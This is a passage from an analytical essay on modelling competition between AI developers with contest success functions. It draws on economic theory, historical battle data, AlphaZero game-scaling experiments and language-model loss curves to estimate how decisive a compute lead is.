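Jia also proved that when performance is effort times independent luck and there are more than two contestants, their chances follow the ratio form if and only if luck has the inverse exponential distribution. The result doesn't hold for two contestants, because ordinary exponential luck then also gives C1/(C1 + C2), as Hirshleifer and Riley showed in 1992. Fu and Lu show that exponential luck no longer gives the ratio form once there is a third contestant. With budgets of 200, 100 and 100, the ratio form gives the contestant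 with the largest budget a 50% chance, while Fu and Lu's formula for exponential luck gives it 53%.

The reason is that the logarithm of exponential luck is a mirror image of the extreme-value distribution, with its long tail on the side of bad luck. With two contestants, only the difference in luck matters, and the difference between two mirror-image shocks is still logistic. With three, a contestant has to beat the better of two rivals, so the direction of the long tail also matters. Fu and Lu describe the mirror-image case as a contest decided by each side's worst moment, and suggest that top-level chess may be like this because one blunder can lose the game.

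A modeller therefore can't use head-to-head results to work out which of these two kinds of luck is at work, or what would happen in a race among three developers. If luck follows an extreme-value distribution, Fu and Lu's results give the odds of every finishing order, which is useful when second place is worth something. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning. If the first wins, the odds that the second beats the third are 3 to 2, or 60%, so the chance that all three finish in that order is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

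### Routes to the ratio form without a skill curve

A simple model of random draws, which grew out of experiments with programs that play the board game Hex, reaches Tullock's formula with almost no assumptions. Each side draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the side holding the highest number wins. Say the sides draw n1 and n2 numbers from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n1 + n2 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first side wins with probability

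n1 / (n1 + n2)

This is the ratio form with r = 1. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because only the ranking of the numbers counts.

The model assumes that draws are independent and that a bigger budget increases the number of draws without making each one better. If a developer's extra attempts partly repeat its earlier ones, so that C units of compute yield only C^0.5 distinct ideas, then r is 0.5.

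Average performance can also be misleading in this model. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.990 for 100 draws and 0.995 for 200. For 1,000 and 2,000 draws, the averages are 0.9990 and 0.9995. The side with twice as many draws still wins two times in three, because the spread of the best draw shrinks as fast as the gap between the averages. But someone who plotted only the averages would see performance approaching a ceiling as a power of compute, and might expect the advantage of a twofold lead to fade.

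Economists had reached the same formula from models of research. In the research tournament of Fullerton and McAfee (1999), which Fu and Lu discuss, each firm runs experiments, each of which produces an idea of random value, and submits its best idea. The best submission wins, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments. Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed that such a tournament is equivalent to a Tullock contest with r = 1, apart from two differences that Jia and colleagues describe. Firms can run only whole numbers of experiments, and the prize is the value of the winning idea, which rises more and more slowly with the total number of experiments. The second difference affects how much firms want to spend but not who wins.

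In a patent race, the prize has a fixed value and goes to whoever finishes first. If a developer with compute C has a constant chance h(C) per unit of time of finishing, as long as nobody has finished yet, its finishing time is exponential. The argument about decaying atoms then applies, and developer 1 wins with probability h(C1)/(h(C1) + h(C2)). This is Tullock's formula if h is proportional to C^r, and r = 1 if each unit of compute runs an independent search.

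A constant rate implies that a developer two years into the race is no closer to finishing than it was on the first day, which poorly describes work that builds on itself. The formula still holds if both rates rise over time in the same proportion, but not if past effort moves one developer closer to the finish than the other.

Impatience changes the formula too. If the developers discount future gains at a rate δ, Jia and colleagues' expression for the value of the race to the first developer, before costs, is the prize times

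h(C1) / (h(C1) + h(C2) + δ)

With rates of 20% and 10% a year and no discounting, the leader's share is 67%. With a discount rate δ of 5% a year, it is 57%, and doubling both developers' rates raises it to 62%. The value of the race is therefore not scale invariant, although doubling both rates doesn't change either side's chance of finishing first. The ratio form returns as δ approaches zero.

### What a win record cannot separate

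A modeller can estimate strength, f(C), up to a constant multiple from a record of wins and losses and each side's compute, but needs more information to split strength into a skill curve and noise. Suppose the side with twice the compute wins two times in three, whether the budgets are 100 and 50 or 1,000 and 500. Logarithmic returns with constant noise explain this record. So do linear returns with noise that grows in proportion to compute, because the skill gap and the noise are then both ten times larger in the bigger contest. Saturating returns with shrinking noise can also explain it, as the random-draws model shows.

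Results at other ratios of compute narrow the choice only a little. If returns are linear and noise is proportional to the two developers' combined compute, a developer that wins 66.7% of the time with a twofold lead would win 77.7% of the time with a fourfold lead, compared with 80% under Tullock's formula. The two models differ greatly only for very large leads, where the leader's chance of winning never exceeds 89% in the linear model.

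Performance also has no natural scale. Applying the same increasing function to every contestant's performance leaves the winner unchanged, which is why Jia's multiplicative luck and McFadden's additive luck can describe the same contest. Hwang similarly notes that nobody knows the right unit for fighting effort, so choosing a contest success function amounts to choosing how to convert soldiers, or any other measured input, into that unit.

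A modeller who wants the odds in more contests of the same kind, at similar levels of compute, needs only f. The split between skill and noise matters when the modeller carries a skill curve from one setting to another, for example from a benchmark to a market, because the same curve gives a different r when the noise is different. Repeated training runs can help separate the two, because the spread in results among systems that a developer trains with the same compute directly measures one kind of luck.

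The record also has to link the contestants. Jia and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 condition that, however the contestants are divided into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. If a group of large systems has never lost to a group of small ones, raising all the large systems' strengths always improves the fit, so the estimates grow without limit. Comparing systems across a wide range of compute therefore requires intermediate systems, close enough that each sometimes loses to the next smaller one.

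### Luck in a match and luck in a race

Win records usually come from short contests, but someone modelling an AI race wants the odds of winning a long one. Suppose a developer has twice its rival's compute and its system wins two-thirds of single matches, which gives r = 1 in Tullock's formula. If the race is instead decided by a best-of-25 series of independent matches, the same system wins 96% of the time. Those odds are about 23 to 1, which corresponds to r = 4.5 for the same compute ratio.

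The individual matches are unchanged, but luck averages out over a series while the advantage in skill accumulates, so decisiveness grows roughly with the square root of the number of matches. Although every match follows Tullock's formula, the series doesn't, because the exponent that reproduces its odds rises with the lead. It is about 4.0 when the developers are nearly equal, 4.5 at a twofold lead and 5.7 at a fourfold lead.

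Some luck, however, lasts for the whole race. If a training run fails or one team happens upon a better algorithm, every later match is affected. Suppose this lasting luck is also logistic, with twice the scale of the luck in a single match. Over a long enough series, the match luck averages out and the better system almost always wins, but which system is better depends on the lasting luck. A developer with twice the compute wins the race only 59% of the time, which corresponds to r = 0.5.

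The same match-level r of 1 is thus compatible with a race-level r of 0.5 or 4.5. Matches between two finished systems can't show which is closer to the truth, because any luck in building them is already fixed. The modeller has to specify which events in the race are random and how many times they occur.

*Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner 2012) similarly models a war as a tug-of-war made up of battles, where the combatants' valuations of winning are private. Each battle is an all-pay auction, in which the higher bid wins for certain. The war as a whole can still follow a Tullock function even though no individual battle does, so a race can follow a ratio form even if the encounters within it don't.

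### Estimates from battles

Few researchers have tried to estimate the form of a contest from real conflicts. Hwang made the most direct attempt. The 315 seventeenth-century battles mentioned earlier come from Gaston Bodart's 1908 military lexicon, and about a third are from the War of the Spanish Succession. Armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers, with a median of 15,000. Hwang chose at random whether to enter each battle from the winner's side or the loser's, then fitted the difference form, the ratio form and the family that contains both. The regressions allowed for differences between armies and between wars.

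| Form fitted | Main estimate (standard error) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | k = 0.0000198 per soldier (0.0000093) | -200.8 |
| Ratio | r = 0.70 (0.12) | -188.2 |
| Family containing both | ρ = 1.13 (0.22) | -188.1 |

The log-likelihood measures fit, with values closer to zero being better, and it separates the forms far more clearly than the share of winners each one predicted. If the difference form were true, a gap this large between it and the full family would arise less than once in a million times, according to a standard likelihood-ratio test. The ratio form fits almost as well as the full family. When Hwang tried other samples and controls, the estimates of ρ stayed between 1.00 and 1.28, where 1 is the ratio form.

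The ratio form's exponent, r, is much less settled. Hwang also fitted the ratio form to 188 observations from the Second World War and got r = 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. A side with a two-to-one advantage wins 62% of the time at the seventeenth-century estimate and 91% at the Second World War estimate. Changes in warfare may explain part of this, but the two data sets also measure different things. The earlier one counts soldiers, while the later one gives only a ratio of combat power, a broader measure of an army's capability. Any advantage a modeller doesn't observe counts as noise, and more noise means a lower r. Without separate figures for the two sides, Hwang also couldn't fit the difference form to the later battles, so they add nothing to the case for the ratio form.

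Other work on battles suggests that these unobserved advantages are large. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) examined battles between 1600 and 1973. In the estimates that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce from it, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27. Increasing the force ratio by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, added about five points. The historians who rated leadership and morale knew who had won, so hindsight may have inflated the estimates for those two factors, although another study of the same data found little sign of this.

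A more serious difficulty is that contestants choose their efforts. Jia and colleagues warn that results feed back into effort, as when a basketball team that has secured its place in the playoffs stops trying. Jia dealt with this in data from the NBA, the American professional league, by dropping games after March 31 and games in which one side led by at least 20 points after three quarters. Normal noise fit the remaining games better than either the ratio or the difference form. But dropping games with big leads removes many of the stronger teams' easy wins, which could distort the estimated odds. The feedback could be stronger among AI developers, since investors give more money to companies whose models are ahead. A record of compute and success would then make compute seem to contribute more than it did.

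The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, something that shifts a contestant's effort but affects the result in no other way. Researchers studying civil war have used rainfall. For AI developers, an interruption in chip supply might work, provided that it didn't change their research in other ways.

Jia and Skaperdas add that technology changes how the contest works. Researchers have divided warfare since 1600 into as many as seven periods, and an exponent that fits one period may not fit the next. A scaling curve could likewise stop fitting when developers adopt a new training method.

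An experimenter who trains the contestants can avoid much of this by assigning the compute, holding the training method fixed, and running enough matches for reliable statistics.

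## Training experiments with game-playing agents

Board games suit this kind of experiment because researchers can set how much compute each agent gets and have the agents play each other thousands of times. Most of the experiments use AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind algorithm that learns a two-player game by playing against itself. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, a tree search explores where those moves lead, and the network then trains on the results of the search.

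### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose the game partly because its difficulty is easy to vary, and used boards from 3x3 to 9x9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved about 2,800 copies of the networks at different points in training. Every pair of copies trained on the same board size played 1,024 matches, with each copy playing each colour half the time, for a total of roughly 700 million matches.

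Jones turned the results into Elo ratings and set perfect play at zero. That was possible because another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9x9, and the best AlphaZero agents played about as well as MoHex.

The relevant curve is the compute frontier, which is the highest rating that any network reached at each level of training compute. The curve from a single training run differs from it because a network of fixed size eventually stops improving. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, one chess network averaged 2,374 Elo points over the first half of a nine-hour training extension and 2,377 over the second half. A developer planning a race cares more about whether a larger network would have kept improving, which the frontier shows.

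On every Hex board, agents on the frontier play no better than random when they have very little compute. As compute increases, their ratings climb in a roughly straight line against its logarithm, then flatten at perfect play. Jones fitted the same slope to all seven boards and got 510 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. On larger boards the climb starts at a higher level of compute, and each step up in board size requires about seven times as much compute for perfect play.

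An agent can also use compute during a match by searching more moves ahead. On the 9x9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. Combined with the training slope, this implies that a tenfold increase in search raises an agent's rating by about 434 points. Neither kind of compute can replace the other indefinitely, because the search can't shrink below a single position and a trained network's rating eventually levels off as its search grows.

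### From an Elo slope to an exponent

Since the climb is a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute, the ratio form applies there, with exponent

r = (Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute) / 400

Jones rounds the Hex slope to 500, which gives r = 1.25. The fitted slope of 510 gives r = 1.275, and Neumann and Gros estimate r at about 1.3 from the same data.

Jones also offers a rule of thumb that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Winning exactly two-thirds of the time would mean odds of 2 to 1, which corresponds to an r of 1 and a slope of 400. The rule is rounded from the fitted slope, which makes a doubling worth 510 × log10(2), or 154 points, and so gives odds of 2.4 to 1 and a 71% chance of winning.

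The rounding matters little at a twofold lead but more at larger ones. With 100 times its opponent's compute, an agent loses about one match in 100 if r = 1, and about one in 360 if r = 1.275.

Jones rounded towards r = 1, the value predicted by the random-draws model described earlier. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses the corresponding slope of 400 points as a benchmark, and treats a steeper slope as a gain in compute efficiency and a shallower one as a loss. By this measure, training on Hex gained more from extra compute than more independent draws alone would provide. In the random-draws model, this means the extra compute must also have improved the quality of each draw.

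### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles on a board whose quadrants rotate after every move. Neumann and Gros trained networks with hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points. They rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

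The frontier was again close to a straight line until agents approached perfect play. The compute exponent (r in their version of Tullock's formula) was 0.55 in both games, equivalent to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Exponent r | Where it comes from | Chance of winning with twice the compute | With ten times the compute | Lead needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Connect Four and Pentago | 0.594 | 0.780 | 54 times |
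| 1 | Jones's two-thirds rule | 0.667 | 0.909 | 9 times |
| 1.275 | Jones's fitted slope | 0.708 | 0.950 | 5.6 times |

With an exponent of 0.55, a developer needs almost ten times as large a compute lead to have a 90% chance of winning the race as it would with an exponent of 1.275.

Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent is less than half of the one for Hex. They suggest that the difference may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width. They also left most training settings at the software's defaults. Better settings could change the exponent, just as researchers revised the early scaling exponents for language models after improving the training schedule. Neumann and Gros therefore put more weight on the existence of a power law than on the value of its exponent.

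Two of the researchers' checks matter for applying the formula to a race. The frontier records the best result at each level of compute, so it could overstate how well a developer that can afford only one training run would do. When the researchers averaged over the repeated runs instead, the exponent barely changed. Agents with similar training might also share the same weaknesses, which would distort ratings based on games against each other, so the researchers rated the Connect Four agents again using only games that involved a perfect solver or deliberately weakened versions of it. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

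Jones also worried about rock-paper-scissors patterns, and re-rated every Hex agent using only matches against a single top agent. The slope rose from 510 to 600, which means r = 1.5. These ratings were noisier, partly because the weakest agents almost never win. About 2,000 points separate random play from perfect play on the 9x9 board, so a random player would win roughly one match in 100,000, and Jones could run only 64,000 matches for each agent. Still, the change shows that the choice of opponents can move r by more than 0.2 with the same agents and game.

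### Oware and checkers

Neumann and Gros also tried Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds. The frontier was again close to straight over several orders of magnitude, with a compute exponent of 0.37. But the largest networks played worse than smaller ones and never reached the frontier, so the exponent is probably unreliable.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found the same reversal in checkers as in Oware. In both games, ratings rise steadily with network size up to a point and then fall. The fall in Oware can't be due to agents reaching perfect play, because other Oware agents, trained with different settings, reached higher ratings.

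The proposed explanation is that Oware and checkers usually end when one side has few or no pieces left, so many different games pass through the same small set of nearly empty boards. This makes these late positions among the most common in the training data. Large Oware networks predicted the outcome of late positions better than small networks did, but they were worse at openings. The improvement matters less than the loss, because tree search can handle a nearly empty board without much help from the network, while good opening play depends on it. The largest network's errors on openings first fell during training and then grew again, which suggests that it learned the openings and later forgot them. The evidence for checkers is weaker because late positions are harder to separate from early ones in the data.

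This reversal concerns network size, and its effect on a race depends on whether developers notice it. A developer that does can go back to a smaller network, so the best achievable skill levels off instead of falling. A developer that uses all its compute on one very large network could end up behind a rival that used less. The contest success functions in earlier sections rule this out, because skill in them always rises with compute.

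The same paper offers some evidence on noise. Neumann and Gros varied AlphaZero's "temperature" setting, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing a move. In Connect Four, the exponent for network size changed with temperature, even within a range where agents remained equally likely to choose a best move in any given position. An exponent measured from matches therefore depends partly on how the agents play those matches, as well as on how training compute affects their skill.

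### Starpilot and Craftax

The most recent experiment uses single-player games instead of board games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The two games were Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, and Craftax, in which the agent fights enemies and descends through dungeons.

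A single-player game has no opponent, so the researchers had to construct contests. Each agent played the same 1,024 levels. For every pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to these results. This setup resembles some AI races more closely than Hex does, since developers usually build their systems separately and customers compare them.

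The researchers fitted a straight line to the best ratings at five training budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP. They then tested the line's predictions at 10 and 100 times the largest budget.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points per tenfold compute | 241 | 224 |
| Exponent r | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Predicted and actual rating at 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Predicted and actual rating at 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

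These predictions are the best test of the fit. At 10^18 FLOP, they are about 40 points off, too high for one agent and too low for the other. At 10^19, both agents are rated about 80 points below the prediction, so an agent on the fitted line would beat the real one 61% of the time. For comparison, the line predicts gains of 900 to 1,000 points between 10^15 and 10^19. Extrapolations of the games' own scores were much less accurate than extrapolations of the ratings.

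Results in Craftax were also irregular at smaller compute budgets. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think that agents in this range were giving up fighting to learn a more rewarding skill, entering the dungeon. Switching skills doesn't require a bigger network, so the smaller one benefited from the extra practice it got with the same compute. They conclude that some reinforcement-learning environments may have no scaling law.

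Hilton, Tang and Schulman had earlier studied a simpler game, CoinRun, in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of successes to failures grew roughly as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.40 and 0.48 in the game's two difficulty modes. If we treat the level as an opponent of fixed strength, these exponents are also values of r.

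| Experiment | Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex, all agents play each other | 510 | 1.275 |
| Jones | Hex, against one top agent | 600 | 1.5 |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 |
| Neumann and Gros | Pentago | 220 | 0.55 |
| Neumann and Gros | Oware | 148 | 0.37 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot | 241 | 0.60 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | 0.56 |
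| Hilton and colleagues | CoinRun, against fixed levels | 160 to 192 | 0.40 to 0.48 |

Apart from Hex, the exponents lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute has a 56% to 60% chance of winning. Most of these results come from two research groups, each of which used similar methods for all its games, so their agreement is weak evidence that Hex is an exception.

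### How straight is the line?

The case for the ratio form depends on the line being straight, so the range of compute each line covers matters. In Hex, going from random to perfect play takes only half an order of magnitude more compute on the 3x3 board and about 3.6 orders of magnitude on the 9x9 board. The range is probably longer in Connect Four, where the weakest fully trained network was almost 1,200 points below the perfect solver. At 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, the frontier needs more than five orders of magnitude to close that gap. The line for Starpilot and Craftax was fitted to two orders of magnitude of compute and tested on two more.

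These ranges are wide enough to rule out linear returns. If skill were linear in compute, about 90% of the gain in skill on the 9x9 board would come from the last tenfold increase in compute. If skill followed a rising power law with β = 0.5, the figure would be 69%. On Jones's fitted line, it is 27%. Hirshleifer's difference form therefore fits these games poorly, as it did Hwang's battles.

A power law with a small exponent is much harder to rule out. If β were 0.05 or -0.05, the frontier on the 9x9 board would stray at most about 50 points from the best straight line over a climb of about 1,860 points. Jones's own comparison suggests that the data can't distinguish between such similar curves. An S-shaped curve fitted the Hex frontiers as well as the three-part line did, and Jones preferred the line because its parameters are easier to interpret. On an S-shaped curve, local decisiveness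 rises to a peak in the middle of the climb and then falls, instead of staying constant.

Suppose the true curve for Starpilot is a saturating power law with β = -0.037. Over the five budgets that the researchers used for fitting, this curve stays within about five points of a straight line, a difference far too small to notice. If we extend the line, the curve falls below it by 34 points at 10^18 FLOP and by 81 points at 10^19. The actual shortfalls were 41 and 80 points.

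This match suggests that returns saturate but doesn't establish it. Craftax was above its line at 10^18 FLOP and below it at 10^19, which no curve of this kind can reproduce. The runs at 10^19 FLOP also used only one network size, with training settings extrapolated from smaller runs, and poor settings could account for some of the shortfall.

Hilton and colleagues' study of a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a battle video game, covers the widest range of compute, about six orders of magnitude. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute for most of the range, but fell below that trend at the highest levels of compute. The slope can't be converted directly into r because the TrueSkill scale is arbitrary here.

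The researchers suspected a ceiling and tried two curves that include one. The first put the ceiling at 35.4 and the second at 54.0, so the data barely constrain its height. They weren't sure they had enough data at high ratings to justify a ceiling at all. The second curve is a saturating power law, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(-α), with α = 0.049. This is close to the value that fits Starpilot, although the two studies used different games and algorithms. If this curve is right, local decisiveness falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, and roughly halves over the range of the data.

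### The plateau near perfect play

Neumann and Gros excluded agents that had nearly reached perfect play from their fits for network size, and Jones's fitted curve stops rising at perfect play. In both cases, the exponent applies only while agents can still improve.

Leaving out the plateau is reasonable if the aim is to measure the slope of the climb. Including it would average the climb with a stretch where compute adds nothing, and the resulting r would describe neither part. In Connect Four, the cut-off also has an independent justification, because the excluded agents were within ten points of a perfect solver. But dropping the points where a line bends will always leave points that look fairly straight, and this is a greater danger in a game like Dota 2, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

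A modeller who applies the exponent to a race also has to account for the limit set by perfect play. Suppose one developer has 100 times its rival's compute and has just reached perfect play on the 9x9 Hex board, which takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. The rival is 1,020 Elo points behind, and the leader wins 99.7% of matches. If both multiply their compute by ten, the leader can't improve, but the rival gains 510 points and the leader's chance of winning falls to 95%. After another tenfold increase, both play perfectly, and the leader's chance is 50% if each side moves first equally often. Tullock's formula would keep the chance at 99.7% because the ratio of their compute hasn't changed.

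In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out when a lead of this kind lasts. They compare a developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose spending is fixed, assuming both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The gap between the two eventually closes on any measure of performance with an upper limit, but it keeps growing on Elo if Elo rises with the logarithm of compute and has no limit.

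The same systems can fit both descriptions, depending on their opponents. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion, so the extra strength of the best chess programs hardly matters against humans. It still matters when the programs play each other. In an AI race, the ratio form is therefore more plausible when the prize goes to the better system than when it goes to any system that passes a fixed standard.

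Whether a ceiling matters for frontier AI depends on the task. Developers can move on to harder tasks when they have nearly solved the old ones, much as Jones moved to larger boards. The Hex results offer some support for extrapolating to harder tasks, because one slope fitted every board size and curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones. But Jones kept the rules and the algorithm the same, and moving from chatbots to scientific research is a much bigger change than moving to a larger board.

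### From small games to frontier AI

Jones's experiment took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards, and the largest runs in the table used 10^19 FLOP. Frontier language models use more than a million times as much training compute. They also learn differently from AlphaZero, which creates its own training data by playing games that each have a definite winner. Most tasks outside games have neither an endless supply of data nor a clear winner.

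Within each study, the agents use the same algorithm and differ mainly in network size and training time, but rival developers also differ in their algorithms and data, which effective compute captures only imperfectly. The exponents also describe single matches between finished agents. The exponent for a whole race could be higher or lower, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of match luck.

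The games therefore give better evidence about the shape of returns than about the value of r. Logarithmic returns are a good approximation over two to six orders of magnitude in several games. A modeller could reasonably use Tullock's formula as the contest success function for developers with similar amounts of compute, at a scale where someone has measured the slope.

Extrapolating an exponent to the frontier is far riskier, because small departures from a straight line add up. Suppose r is 0.6 at 10^16 FLOP, which is about the Starpilot value. If returns are exactly logarithmic, r is still 0.6 at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer with twice its rival's compute wins 60% of the time. If β is 0.05, r rises to 1.9 and the developer's chance of winning rises to 79%, while if β is -0.05, r falls to 0.19 and the chance falls to 53%.

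## Language-model training runs and the choice of skill scale

Language models have the best-measured scaling curves in AI, which cover far larger compute budgets than the Hex or Starpilot experiments. But a training run produces a loss instead of a record of wins, so a modeller first has to convert loss into skill.

### How loss falls with compute

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

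As with the compute frontier in games, researchers keep the best result at each budget, which here is the lowest loss. The results fit

L(C) = E + AC^(-α)

The floor E exists because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. The rest, AC^(-α), is the reducible loss, which I'll write as R(C).

The early exponents are now mostly of historical interest. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first well-known law in 2020, and the Chinchilla study of 2022 revised it after finding a better balance between model size and data. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put the older α at 0.057 and use a Chinchilla-style fit for their own work:

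L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(-0.155)

Fogelson and colleagues still used nearly the same exponent in 2026. With α = 0.155, doubling compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss, and a tenfold increase removes 30%. The exponent may change. Fogelson and colleagues note that some algorithmic improvements raise it instead of just multiplying effective compute.

The newest frontier figures can't update the estimate of α, because that requires losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI published the losses of its main models in November 2026, but plotted them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

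### Two ways to turn loss into skill

The obvious conversion is to set skill equal to minus loss. Then

s(C) = -1.7 - 1070 × C^(-0.155)

which is the saturating power law, with a ceiling at -1.7. Local decisiveness is αR(C)/σ, so it shrinks in step with the reducible loss.

The alternative is to set skill equal to minus the logarithm of reducible loss. The power law then turns into a straight line:

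s(C) = -ln(1070 × C^(-0.155)) = 0.155 ln C - ln 1070

Returns are logarithmic, and the contest has Tullock's ratio form with r = 0.155/σ.

Both conversions use the same training runs and rank models identically. To compare them, suppose a developer with 2 × 10^24 FLOP beats one with 10^24 FLOP two times in three. This requires σ = 0.030 if skill is minus loss, and σ = 0.155 (so r = 1) if skill is minus the logarithm of reducible loss. In the table, the leader always has twice its rival's compute.

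| Rival's compute (FLOP) | Rival's reducible loss | Leader's lead in loss | Leader's chance, skill = minus loss | Leader's chance, skill = minus log reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 0.042 | 80% | 67% |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.021 | 67% | 67% |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 58% | 67% |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 54% | 67% |

If skill is defined as negative loss, the log-odds advantage from a twofold compute lead falls by about half each time both budgets grow a hundredfold. The exponent determines how quickly the advantage shrinks. With the 2020 value of 0.057, the leader would still win 63% of the time at 10^26.

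The logarithmic conversion also has a weakness, because it depends on the estimate of the floor, E. Suppose the true floor is 1.7 but a modeller subtracts 1.6. A constant 0.1 then remains in the reducible loss however good the models get, and at 10^26 FLOP the modeller's skill curve rises only half as fast as it should. If the modeller subtracts 1.75 instead, skill becomes infinite at a little under 10^28 FLOP. An error of a few percent in E can therefore change the apparent shape of returns, and such an error is hard to detect from the runs themselves.

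Neither conversion gives r. The training runs give α, but loss curves don't measure σ, the amount of luck in the contest.

### From loss to finished tasks

One way to choose between the conversions is to work out what a lower loss does for somebody using the model. Fogelson and colleagues, extending an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues from 2023, start with a single token. Ignoring the floor, a reducible loss of R corresponds to getting that token right with probability exp(-R). If a task needs T correct tokens in a row and the errors are independent, the model completes it with probability

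accuracy = exp(-R)^T = exp(-RT) = exp(-ATC^(-α))

When RT is small, exp(-RT) is close to 1 - RT, so the error rate ε is about RT. Therefore

ln(1/ε) ≈ α ln C - ln(AT)

Accuracy can't exceed 1, but ln(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, has no upper limit. It rises by the same amount whenever the error rate halves, whether from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Each halving takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, a factor that Fogelson and colleagues put at roughly 90.

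Real tokens aren't independent, and a wrong token sometimes does no harm. The derivation is still useful because it lets us build a contest in which the luck comes from whether each attempt succeeds, so we don't have to assume any noise distribution.

Suppose two developers race to solve one hard problem. Their systems make attempts at random times and at the same average rate, and the first to succeed wins. By the argument about decaying atoms, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total success rate, so its strength is its accuracy, exp(-ATC^(-α)). This is the same as the contest in which skill is minus loss, with σ = 1/T. Longer tasks lower σ, so the same difference in loss gives the stronger side better odds.

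Now consider a customer who gives both systems the same kind of job over and over, and drops whichever is first to fail a job that the other completes. The first developer's odds are

accuracy1 × ε2 / (accuracy2 × ε1)

so strength is accuracy/ε. Once both systems are reliable, this is close to 1/ε, which grows as C^α. The contest approaches the ratio form with r = α, whatever the length of the task.

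The next table applies the fitted law to ten-token tasks. The leader has 100 times its rival's compute.

| Compute of the two developers (FLOP) | Accuracy | Leader's chance, first success wins | Leader's chance, first lone failure loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 and 10^22 | 13% and 1.6% | 89% | 90% |
| 10^26 and 10^24 | 37% and 13% | 74% | 80% |
| 10^28 and 10^26 | 61% and 37% | 62% | 73% |
| 10^30 and 10^28 | 79% and 61% | 56% | 70% |
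| 10^32 and 10^30 | 89% and 79% | 53% | 68% |

When neither system is any good, the two contests are almost the same. As the systems improve, the leader's chance falls towards 50% if one success is enough, and towards 67% if the customer cares about reliability. So the choice of skill scale is partly a question about what the prize rewards. (An r of 0.155 is very low. A customer who waited for a long series of lone failures before choosing would make the contest more decisive, for the same reason that a long match does.)

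Benchmark scores can be read in the same two ways. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The gains fell from 2.3 points to 1.5, but each one closed about a third of the remaining gap to a 93.5% ceiling, which shrank from 7.1 points to 4.8 and then 3.3. Whether progress appears to slow therefore depends on the scale, though three scores without compute figures can't establish a trend.

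Results from larger collections of benchmarks mostly support the logarithmic reading. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies in which scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against log compute, and a general factor behind many scores rises with log compute. If the S-curve is logistic, the odds of a correct answer are proportional to a power of compute, as in CoinRun.

### Does the big spender's advantage fade?

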